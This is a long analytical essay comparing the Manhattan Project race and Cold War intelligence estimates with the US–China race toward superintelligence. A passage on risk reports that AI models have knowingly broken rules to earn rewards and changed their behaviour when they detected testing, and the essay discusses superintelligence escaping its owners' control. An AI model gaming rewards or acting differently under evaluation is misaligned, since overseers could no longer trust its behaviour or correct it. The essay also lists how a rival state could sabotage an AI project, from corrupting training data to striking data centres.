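Nearly all the scientists' reliable information was about what Germany could do. They knew very little about what it had decided to do, and assumed it had made the same choice they would have made in its place. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which treats the race as a mistake, accepts that they were right to press for a bomb given the intelligence they had in 1942.

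### The German decision

Belfield says that Hitler decided against an atomic program in June 1942 for three reasons. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, other weapons needed the same workers and materials, and Heisenberg could not rule out that a fission explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, places the main decision earlier and at a lower level of authority. In late 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, Army Ordnance judged that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. The physicists then had to persuade politicians that their work mattered, partly to avoid being sent to the front. Heisenberg told them that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect", and that Germany should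 continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same. He did not promise a bomb in time for the war. Speer backed the research, but Germany never built the factories a bomb required.

Houghton's version is closer to Belfield's. Houghton writes that the German uranium committee gave up on separating isotopes in June 1942 and that Hitler chose to spend the money on rockets. Walker, who does not mention the atmosphere, is probably the better guide here, since Houghton's subject is American intelligence and Belfield worked mainly from a general history of the bomb and Ellsberg's memoir. All three agree that the main reason was that a bomb would come too late.

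Belfield's claim that the United States was also never in a desperate race with Germany is right about the later years of the war but less so about the beginning. Walker judges that the two projects were comparable, with similar results, until the summer of 1942. After that the difference became enormous. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks in total on nuclear research, against perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets. At the official prewar exchange rate, 5 million marks was about $2 million, or a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. In early 1942 the Americans did have a rival, though not one with a long lead, and their larger mistake was about what Germany would do next.

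Some people have credited the German physicists for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists describes a quiet consensus among them to play down the bomb so that they would not have to give one to Hitler. This is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's talk of unimaginable explosives. Walker thinks the claim that Heisenberg was trying to prevent all nuclear weapons is a postwar reinterpretation, and that Heisenberg mainly feared American bombs falling on Germany.

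### Why the Allies did not know

If Walker is right, there was no single order that a spy could have stolen. A German army office had passed a research project to civilians, and the same famous physicists kept working on it. From a distance, this could easily have looked like a program making progress.

Better information reached Britain. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) describes reports in the summer of 1942 from Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor who spied for the British, and from three German physicists who used visits to the Norwegian heavy water plant to tell the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. The British did not share these reports with the United States. According to FAS, British scientists were sure by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but they made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what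 they did hear.

The Americans might have doubted the 1942 reports even if they had seen them. One of the three physicists was Karl Wirtz, whom American scientists considered Heisenberg's right-hand man and a likely member of any German bomb project. Wirtz was telling the truth, but a German government with a bomb program would have wanted the Allies to hear the same thing.

### What the Alsos mission found

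In 1943 Groves took charge of atomic intelligence and sent his own investigators, the Alsos mission, to Europe. The mission combined soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash with scientists, and followed close behind the Allied armies. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg for years, became its scientific chief in May 1944. Goudsmit knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, so he could not reveal anything about it if the Germans caught him.

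In Belgium the mission learned that the mining company Union Minière had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940. That figure would have supported Compton's worst fears. The mission found evidence of Germany's actual progress in Strasbourg, which Pash entered on 25 November 1944. He found several German physicists hiding in a hospital dressed as medical staff. They told him almost nothing, but they had left behind thousands of papers, including ordinary letters in which colleagues gossiped about their work.

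Germany had obtained the uranium, but Goudsmit could see from these papers that it had not separated any significant amount of uranium-235. As late as August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor, and Goudsmit judged them to be about where the Americans had been in 1940.

Bush was convinced, and told Eisenhower's chief of staff that Eisenhower could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed them. In December the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, sent Moe Berg to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg had a pistol and orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb, but he left the pistol in his pocket. Groves was more guarded than Bush, and wrote in March 1945 that the Strasbourg papers "tend[ed] to confirm" that Germany was behind. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes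 French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later called the evidence irrefutable and pointed out that it came eight months before the first American test.

### Why almost everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home to a Communist colleague, and it suited the head of the British team to remove everyone who was not British. Rotblat also had a wife stuck in Poland. His moral objection could still have been sincere, but these other pressures make him a less perfect example of a scientist who left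 because the German threat had gone.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and would argue about its use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide what happened to their work.

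Rotblat was not a neutral judge of the people who stayed, but Richard Feynman said something similar about himself in a television interview decades later. He had joined because of the danger from Germany, and when Germany was defeated it did not occur to him to reconsider. Secrecy may have helped keep the scientists working in the first months. Groves's biographer Stan Norris writes, in a comment on Wellerstein's post, that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany for that purpose. But secrecy cannot explain why they kept working, and at a faster pace, after 8 May 1945, when everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered.

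Officials had a use for the bomb against Japan that did not depend on Germany. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a possible first target. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, two months before documents captured at Strasbourg indicated that Germany had no bomb. In April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb's purpose was to win the war sooner and with fewer American deaths. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the aim shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to striking first with an American one. American intelligence had dismissed Japan as a potential atomic power, so by this stage there was no race to build the first bomb.

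The War Department had reason to worry about ending the war with nothing to show for the $2 billion it had already spent. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) recorded a conversation in which Representative Engel of the Appropriations Committee threatened to demand an investigation into what the money was buying. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who was running war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring relentless criticism.

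This is good evidence that officials felt pressure to finish, but weaker evidence of the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with a bad investment because of what you have already put into it. Most of the money had gone on construction, and the large plants had been built by the end of 1944. Finishing the bomb would cost far less than had already been spent, so an official who ignored past spending could still have chosen to go on.

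Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat first published the story in 1985, and Wellerstein finds the remark believable but a little "too perfect". Groves's own statements are better evidence of his attitude. In his April 1945 memorandum, he told the secretary of war that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. In 1954 he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took over the project.

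The Alsos mission, set up to find out whether Germany had a bomb, shows the same change of purpose. Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's day-to-day foreign intelligence, had expected to close down the mission's atomic work once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Instead, the mission got its own equipment and more staff in January 1945. Houghton shows that its main aim by then was to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands.

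We learn a good deal from this about Groves and his officers but rather little about the scientists. Hardly any of the scientists seem to have stayed at Los Alamos mainly to get ahead of the Soviet Union. Curiosity and habit explain their behaviour better. The officials' most important reason for continuing was probably Japan, with the Soviet Union a growing second, and neither their reasons nor the scientists' depended on a German bomb.

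### Whether China has a crash program for AGI

Advocates of an American crash program for AGI often assume that China already has one or soon will. The Alsos story suggests treating what China can do and what its government has decided to do as separate questions. Comparisons between Chinese and American models help answer only the first, because a country could be close behind in AI without having a state program aimed at AGI.

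Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, doubts that there is such a program. In Brookings' June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals, schools, drug research and government offices. He compares this to their earlier approach to the internet. He sees an almost ideological focus on AGI in the US, with companies racing one another to reach it first.

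China's official plans mostly support him. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are goals for spreading a technology, and the plan sets no date for AGI.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appears on the same podcast, agrees that Beijing is chasing applications while American companies chase AGI. But he doesn't think the race is only an American invention. He says both sides use the idea for their own purposes, and that it is more deeply built into policy in China, whereas Washington often uses it to justify policies after the fact. He adds that there will be no official notice when AGI arrives, and that some people would say a form of it already has. A government could therefore reach AGI, or something people would call AGI, while aiming only at useful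 applications.

There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said plainly that his company's aim is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

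Chan accepts that some Chinese founders talk this way but doesn't think it is their overriding aim. In any case, a founder's ambition is weak evidence of the government's. Liang's plans don't show that Beijing has a crash program, just as Sam Altman's plans for superintelligence don't show that Washington has one. The inference is perhaps a little stronger in China, where the state has more power over companies and could quickly turn a private project into a public one. The Chinese leadership does this in *AI 2027*, but it hasn't visibly happened in reality.

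The state's support for chips is more substantial. China set up a third national semiconductor fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In December 2025 Reuters reported on what it called China's Manhattan Project, a secret effort to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Engineers in Shenzhen, including former employees of the Dutch company ASML, had built a working prototype of the light source and the machine around it, though it had not yet made a usable chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

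The name fits quite well, since the effort is secret, the state directs it, and it aims to acquire a technology that a rival already has. But it will produce a machine for making chips, which China would want whether it was pursuing AGI, putting AI in every factory, or making phones without depending on American permission. Edelman says that China also has more spare electricity capacity than the United States and is adding more. All of that capacity would be useful to steelworks and electric cars as well as to an AGI program.

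Chips and power, like the thousand tons of Belgian uranium, show what a program could draw on if there were one. They also set limits. Chan thinks American export controls are slowing Chinese companies by restricting their compute, at least for now. A government that wanted AGI above everything else would probably pool the country's scarce chips in one or two projects, and there is no public sign that Beijing has done so.

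If China began a secret AGI program, observers might also see its best researchers stop publishing, as American physicists did in the war, and its companies stop releasing the weights of their strongest models. In late 2026 leading Chinese companies were still releasing weights. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That suggests concern about losing secrets or people, but it is a much weaker measure than moving research into a closed laboratory.

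On this evidence, China more likely than not has no state crash program for AGI, although it has something like one for chip-making equipment. This judgment could go out of date quickly. A German spy would have been right to report in the summer of 1941 that the United States had no serious bomb program, but a year later the Army was taking over the work.

### Two differences from 1942

In 1942 the United States could not ask Germany about its bomb work because the two countries were at war. China is a large trading partner, and its leaders talk to Washington about AI. The two governments held their first official talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which was more powerful than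 any chip the export rules had previously allowed. By contrast, when the Soviet Union, then an ally, asked for 25 pounds of uranium metal in 1943, Groves agreed to a single kilogram and did not deliver it until February 1945.

Talks between rivals can mislead. In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. By Walker's account, he told Bohr that atomic bombs were feasible and that Germany was working on them, because he hoped to learn how far the Americans had got. Bohr came away believing that Germany was trying to build a bomb, only a few months before the German army gave up on the idea. Chinese and American officials who discuss AI have similar reasons to seek information and to doubt what they hear. But they can meet again and check one statement against the next, which Bohr and Heisenberg could not do.

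The second difference is that so much Chinese work is public. American researchers can download Chinese models, test them and read the papers that explain how the developers trained them. In 1942 the Allies had no such access, and they couldn't read their German rivals' letters until an army reached Strasbourg. Public models show roughly what the leading companies can do and how they are doing it. There could still be a secret project elsewhere, but it would have to draw on the same limited supply of chips and researchers.

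An American government could therefore find out that it was wrong about China much sooner than Groves found out about Germany, but it might not change course. The scientists of 1944 learned that they had been wrong about Germany in time to stop, and nearly all of them carried on for other reasons. American AI companies already have other reasons to continue. They are competing with one another for customers and investors, and by Chan's account they would be racing toward AGI whatever China did.

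## What being first with the bomb was worth, and whether AI would be different

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. People who want to win a race to superintelligence usually assume the winner would gain an enormous advantage, perhaps a permanent one. The American monopoly is the closest precedent, and American leaders got surprisingly little from it.

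### Four years as the only nuclear power

For one thing, they had very few bombs. The official numbers appear in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, while Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives a higher series:

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official numbers are probably more accurate. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile seems to have held parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 32. In both series, the United States added most of its bombs in 1948 and 1949, when its monopoly was nearly over. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces had first estimated that it needed hundreds of bombs.

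Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

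The Americans did not get far with bluffing, even though secrecy about numbers can help a government bluff. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and the Western allies got around the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, and it probably made western Europeans feel safer, but it did not make him withdraw from eastern Europe.

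The United States also offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would surrender its bombs in stages, taking each step only after the matching part of the control system was in place.

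The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before inspections began and would not give up its veto. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors toured Soviet factories, whereas the Soviet proposal would have made it destroy them before anyone could check what Moscow was doing. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by F. G. Gosling, neither side changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. Moscow continued its crash program, which produced a bomb about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

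A monopoly on a decisive weapon could be worth more than the Americans got from theirs. They had few bombs until 1948, and they faced a Soviet army that could have overrun much of western Europe. A few people in the West wanted to threaten or start a war while the monopoly lasted, but Truman's government did not take their advice. A more ruthless government might have, and Stalin might have got much more out of a four-year monopoly than Truman did. The record of 1945 to 1949 may therefore understate the value of keeping a dangerous rival from being first.

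### The argument that an AI lead would grow

The Soviet Union caught up in four years because American bombs did not help American physicists design better ones. AI may be different. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column (Thiessen, 2026), quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who contrasts AI with missiles. Brose says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in ICBMs during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. But better AI helps build the next generation of AI, he argues, so the leader keeps improving faster than the follower can. He concludes that a country can lose "a lead that is never recoverable".

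The idea is much older than Brose's company, Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A more concrete version appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would match Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade's progress in a year.

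Part of this is already happening. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only one part of research, and the argument holds only if AI does nearly all of the research.

### A six-month lead in numbers

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers usually model this kind of feedback. If A is an AI system's capability, its rate of growth depends on A itself:

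dA/dt = kAʳ

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If r is 1 and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, however long this goes on. Now set r to 2 and choose k so that the leader goes from 1 to 2 in the first year. With t in months, the leader's capability is then 24/(24 − t):

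| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The lead is six months in every row, but by the last row the leader is five times as capable as the follower. Ord describes this effect when he warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

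The same table also shows a weakness in Brose's argument. The follower still reaches every level of capability the leader does, six months later. It falls further behind in relative terms, but whether that matters depends on whether some level is enough for a country to defend itself.

Nuclear weapons had such a level. CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009* lists 235 American bombs and one Soviet bomb in 1949, and 20,434 American and 1,605 Soviet bombs in 1960. The American lead had grown by more than 18,000 bombs, yet the United States was in much greater danger in 1960, because 1,605 bombs were more than enough to destroy it. If AI has a similar threshold, a follower only has to get through the months before reaching it. Brose is right if AI has no such threshold, or if the leader uses those months to disarm the follower.

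The result in the table also depends on several assumptions that could easily fail:

- **No leaks.** Suppose that in month 21 the follower steals the model that the leader had a month earlier, and has the chips to run it. Its capability jumps from 2.67 to 6, and the leader's multiple falls from 3 to 1.33. The gap then starts to widen again, so the follower would have to keep stealing.
- **No strongly diminishing returns.** In one version of the model, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add (it is 1 if twice as many get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work), and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is larger than λ, then r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the leader's multiple shrinks toward 1. Nobody can yet measure either number for research that AI does entirely by itself.
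- **No hard limit on speed.** The formula gives infinite capability in month 24, which won't happen. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink toward zero, and training a model or making a chip always takes some time. Progress could still be faster than exponential for a while.
- **No ceiling.** If capability levels off at 16, the leader gets there in month 22.5 and the follower in month 28.5, and after that they are equal.

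A shortage of compute could stop the acceleration early, because each copy of an AI researcher needs chips for itself and its experiments. But in Ord's version of the model, a country with four times as much compute would progress about 2.6 times as fast at any given level of capability if λ is 0.7, so its lead in months would grow too. This supports Parrack's view that America's larger supply of compute matters more than its research lead of a few months.

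### The case that there is no finish line

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, wrote *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* for the Asia Society. He rejects the idea of a decisive lead, arguing that AI develops continuously along many dimensions, with no single point at which one country wins. He notes that even the U.S. nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

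His evidence is mostly that advantages in AI have disappeared quickly. He says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was once 12 to 14 months and had shrunk to two or three by the spring of 2026, even though the United States was tightening its chip controls. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. Soon after Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its hacking ability, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at hacking.

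He also doubts that a better model quickly makes an army stronger. Approving a model for secret American military use can take more than a year, and he cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. Even if the United States built superintelligence first, he writes, its advantage might last only weeks or months unless it was willing to use the system, untested, in an all-out attack on China. Truman was in a similar position before 1949, when the monopoly on the bomb was of little use to a government that did not want a war.

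Graylin is persuasive about AI as it was in early 2026. But a lead that shrinks while people still direct most of the research may not shrink once they no longer do. In the table, the leader's multiple hardly changes during the first year, so an observer in month 12 could reasonably report that nothing dramatic was happening. The procurement delays are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably not let paperwork delay it for a year.

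Still, people who predict a permanent lead bear the burden of proof. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a small advantage in frontier models is supposed to become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Advocates usually answer that superintelligence would overcome all these constraints. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes that powerful, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

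### Whether a rival would wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, as the advocates claim, its rivals would try to stop it. They would be at the leader's mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists.

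*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly aggressive steps that a rival could take. The rival would start by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt their training data or models. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could fire missiles at the building. Developers could bury their data centres, but this would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be especially exposed, because its desert compound would be visible to satellites and many of the best researchers inside would be Chinese citizens.

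Their historical precedents are less convincing. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Governments have attacked other nuclear programs. For example, Allied saboteurs and bombers hit the German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway in 1943, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Germany and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China do.

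*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that a rival would strike. Political leaders have never seen a superintelligent system and may dismiss the idea as science fiction. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. The paper doesn't rule out an attack, however. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

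The theory also fits poorly with present events. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several large companies were already pursuing superintelligence, and those companies have continued openly and spent more every year. A defender could reply that none of them is close enough yet to provoke an attack, but rivals would then have to recognize when one was. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody can verify what other countries are doing, yet their standoff needs much of the same information. They propose inspections to provide it, which makes the standoff look more like an arms-control agreement than they suggest.

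The threat of sabotage probably can't hold back superintelligence indefinitely, but it would make a national crash program riskier than the Manhattan Project was. German bombers could not reach Oak Ridge, and as far as anyone knows, Germany never learned what the plants there were for.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, leave open whether superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They take the advocates' word for it and ask what follows. A race only makes sense, they argue, if superintelligence would be decisive and if governments know this and care most about their own survival. But if both are true, then racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

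- **War.** A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be little reason to race against it. It could avoid one by keeping the project secret, which would be nearly impossible at this scale. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to stop for safety.
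- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** A system that could defeat every foreign army could also help whoever controlled it to take over at home. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that it was meant to protect.

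Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up payoffs, in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

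With these numbers, holding back takes little trust, since it is the better choice for any country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival doing the same. But the result depends heavily on the payoffs, and 0 is an oddly high score for a country at the mercy of a rival with superintelligent AI. The assumption of a decisive advantage makes racing very dangerous, but it also makes it dangerous to be the only country that stops. If stopping alone scored −50 and racing alone scored 9, a country would have to be more than 98 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. This would still be a trust dilemma, but hardly any government would trust a rival that much without inspections.

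Katzke and Futerman give an example of their own in which a government would race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. So it goes ahead. They propose a verified agreement, which would reverse the decision if it cut the 20 percent to 5. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI. That was probably truer in 2024 than it is now, when the leading AI companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to train new models.

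Another reply to the trap is that a government may hurry because it expects a rival that isn't racing today to start in two years. The Americans of 1942 were in a somewhat similar position, since Germany had given up, and they built the bomb without anyone attacking them over it. The argument also doesn't apply to people who merely want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge.

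Aschenbrenner replies that a comfortable lead makes a race safer, because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would let the United States gain such a lead without attacking. They say it also assumes that the United States would want safety rules and could persuade or force China to accept them, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants such rules.

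The lead also leaves less time for safety work than Aschenbrenner suggests. In the table, the leader's capability doubles in the six weeks between month 21 and month 22.5. Those controlling the system would have that long to find out whether methods that worked on the weaker version still worked on the stronger one, and stopping for six months to make sure would use up the entire lead.

### Igniting the atmosphere and losing control

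In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller warned that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough heat to fuse more of them, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found this extremely unlikely, and physicists at Los Alamos later made a fuller calculation. They compared the heat burning nitrogen could produce with the heat it would lose as radiation. Even when they chose assumptions that favoured a fire, the losses were larger, so any fire would go out. They wrote this up in 1946 and still recommended more work on the question.

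Oppenheimer had taken the problem to Arthur Compton. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Both accounts seem to come from a 1959 magazine article, so the exact number may be unreliable.

Hendrycks and colleagues date the worry to after Germany's defeat, but Compton's remark makes much better sense in 1942, when he feared Germany might have bombs by the following year. If the story is true, he believed he was losing a race and still refused to accept more than a tiny risk to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of ten percent or more.

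Compton could set a limit because physicists could calculate whether the risk was below it. They knew which reactions mattered and roughly how much energy each would release, and they could use the most pessimistic value for every uncertain number. Such calculations can still go wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

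Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a system more capable than its makers. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and a system may act differently once people start using it. Rendall and colleagues point to models that have knowingly broken rules to earn a reward, and to models that can often tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. The physicists did not face this last problem, because nitrogen burns the same way whether or not it is being tested.

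AI developers can build a slightly stronger system, study it and then decide whether to continue, whereas the physicists could not run a small trial of the first atomic explosion. This advantage helps only if progress is slow enough for people to learn something at each step, and if a system that behaves well at one level continues to do so at the next. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. A review from the same year concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large threat to humanity's existence or that they pose none. That is a fair summary of the evidence, which comes nowhere near showing that the risk is as low as three in a million.

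A bomb has no aims of its own, so the United States could keep its 13 bombs in storage in 1947 while it argued about what to do with them. A superintelligent system might escape its owners' control, in which case they would be no better off than the country that came second.

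## How the missile gap was estimated and how it was corrected

Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, US intelligence agencies had to estimate how many it could deliver to American territory. They were badly wrong twice, first about bombers and then about ICBMs, and the first mistake led to the second. The CIA and the State Department have since released much of the text of the estimates. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a formerly secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

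### The bomber gap

At the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow, the Soviet Union showed one example of a new heavy jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison. During rehearsals a year later, American observers saw as many as ten flying together. In a briefing (National Security Archive, *May Day*, 1955), officials told the National Security Council that the Soviet bomber program must be well ahead of their estimate, which had projected only 50 heavy jets in service by mid-1957.

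On 13 July 1955, at the annual air display in Moscow, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, ten in one formation and nine in each of two more. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years, and at one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

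According to a popular story, the same aircraft circled round and flew past twice at the air show, but Kaplan says nobody has confirmed this. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* mentions a later belief that Soviet deception at the show set off the scare.

Analysts used other evidence and several assumptions to get from 28 aircraft to a forecast of 500. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from German aerial photographs taken during the war. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up at the rate usual in American aircraft plants, and that the Soviet Union would soon open a second factory. They also believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets, which Americans calculated would take about 500 bombers. The factory figures and the list of targets seemed to confirm each other, but both rested on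 guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted.

Edward Proctor, who ran economic analysis at the CIA, tested the Air Force's estimate of Bison bomber production by having his staff collect the tail numbers visible in photographs of the planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, but the Air Force estimate required batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

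According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2 photographs from the summer of 1956 disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. The official forecasts took longer to fall. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House by the president's son, shows that the 1957 estimate still projected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, while the 1958 estimate projected 100 to 200.

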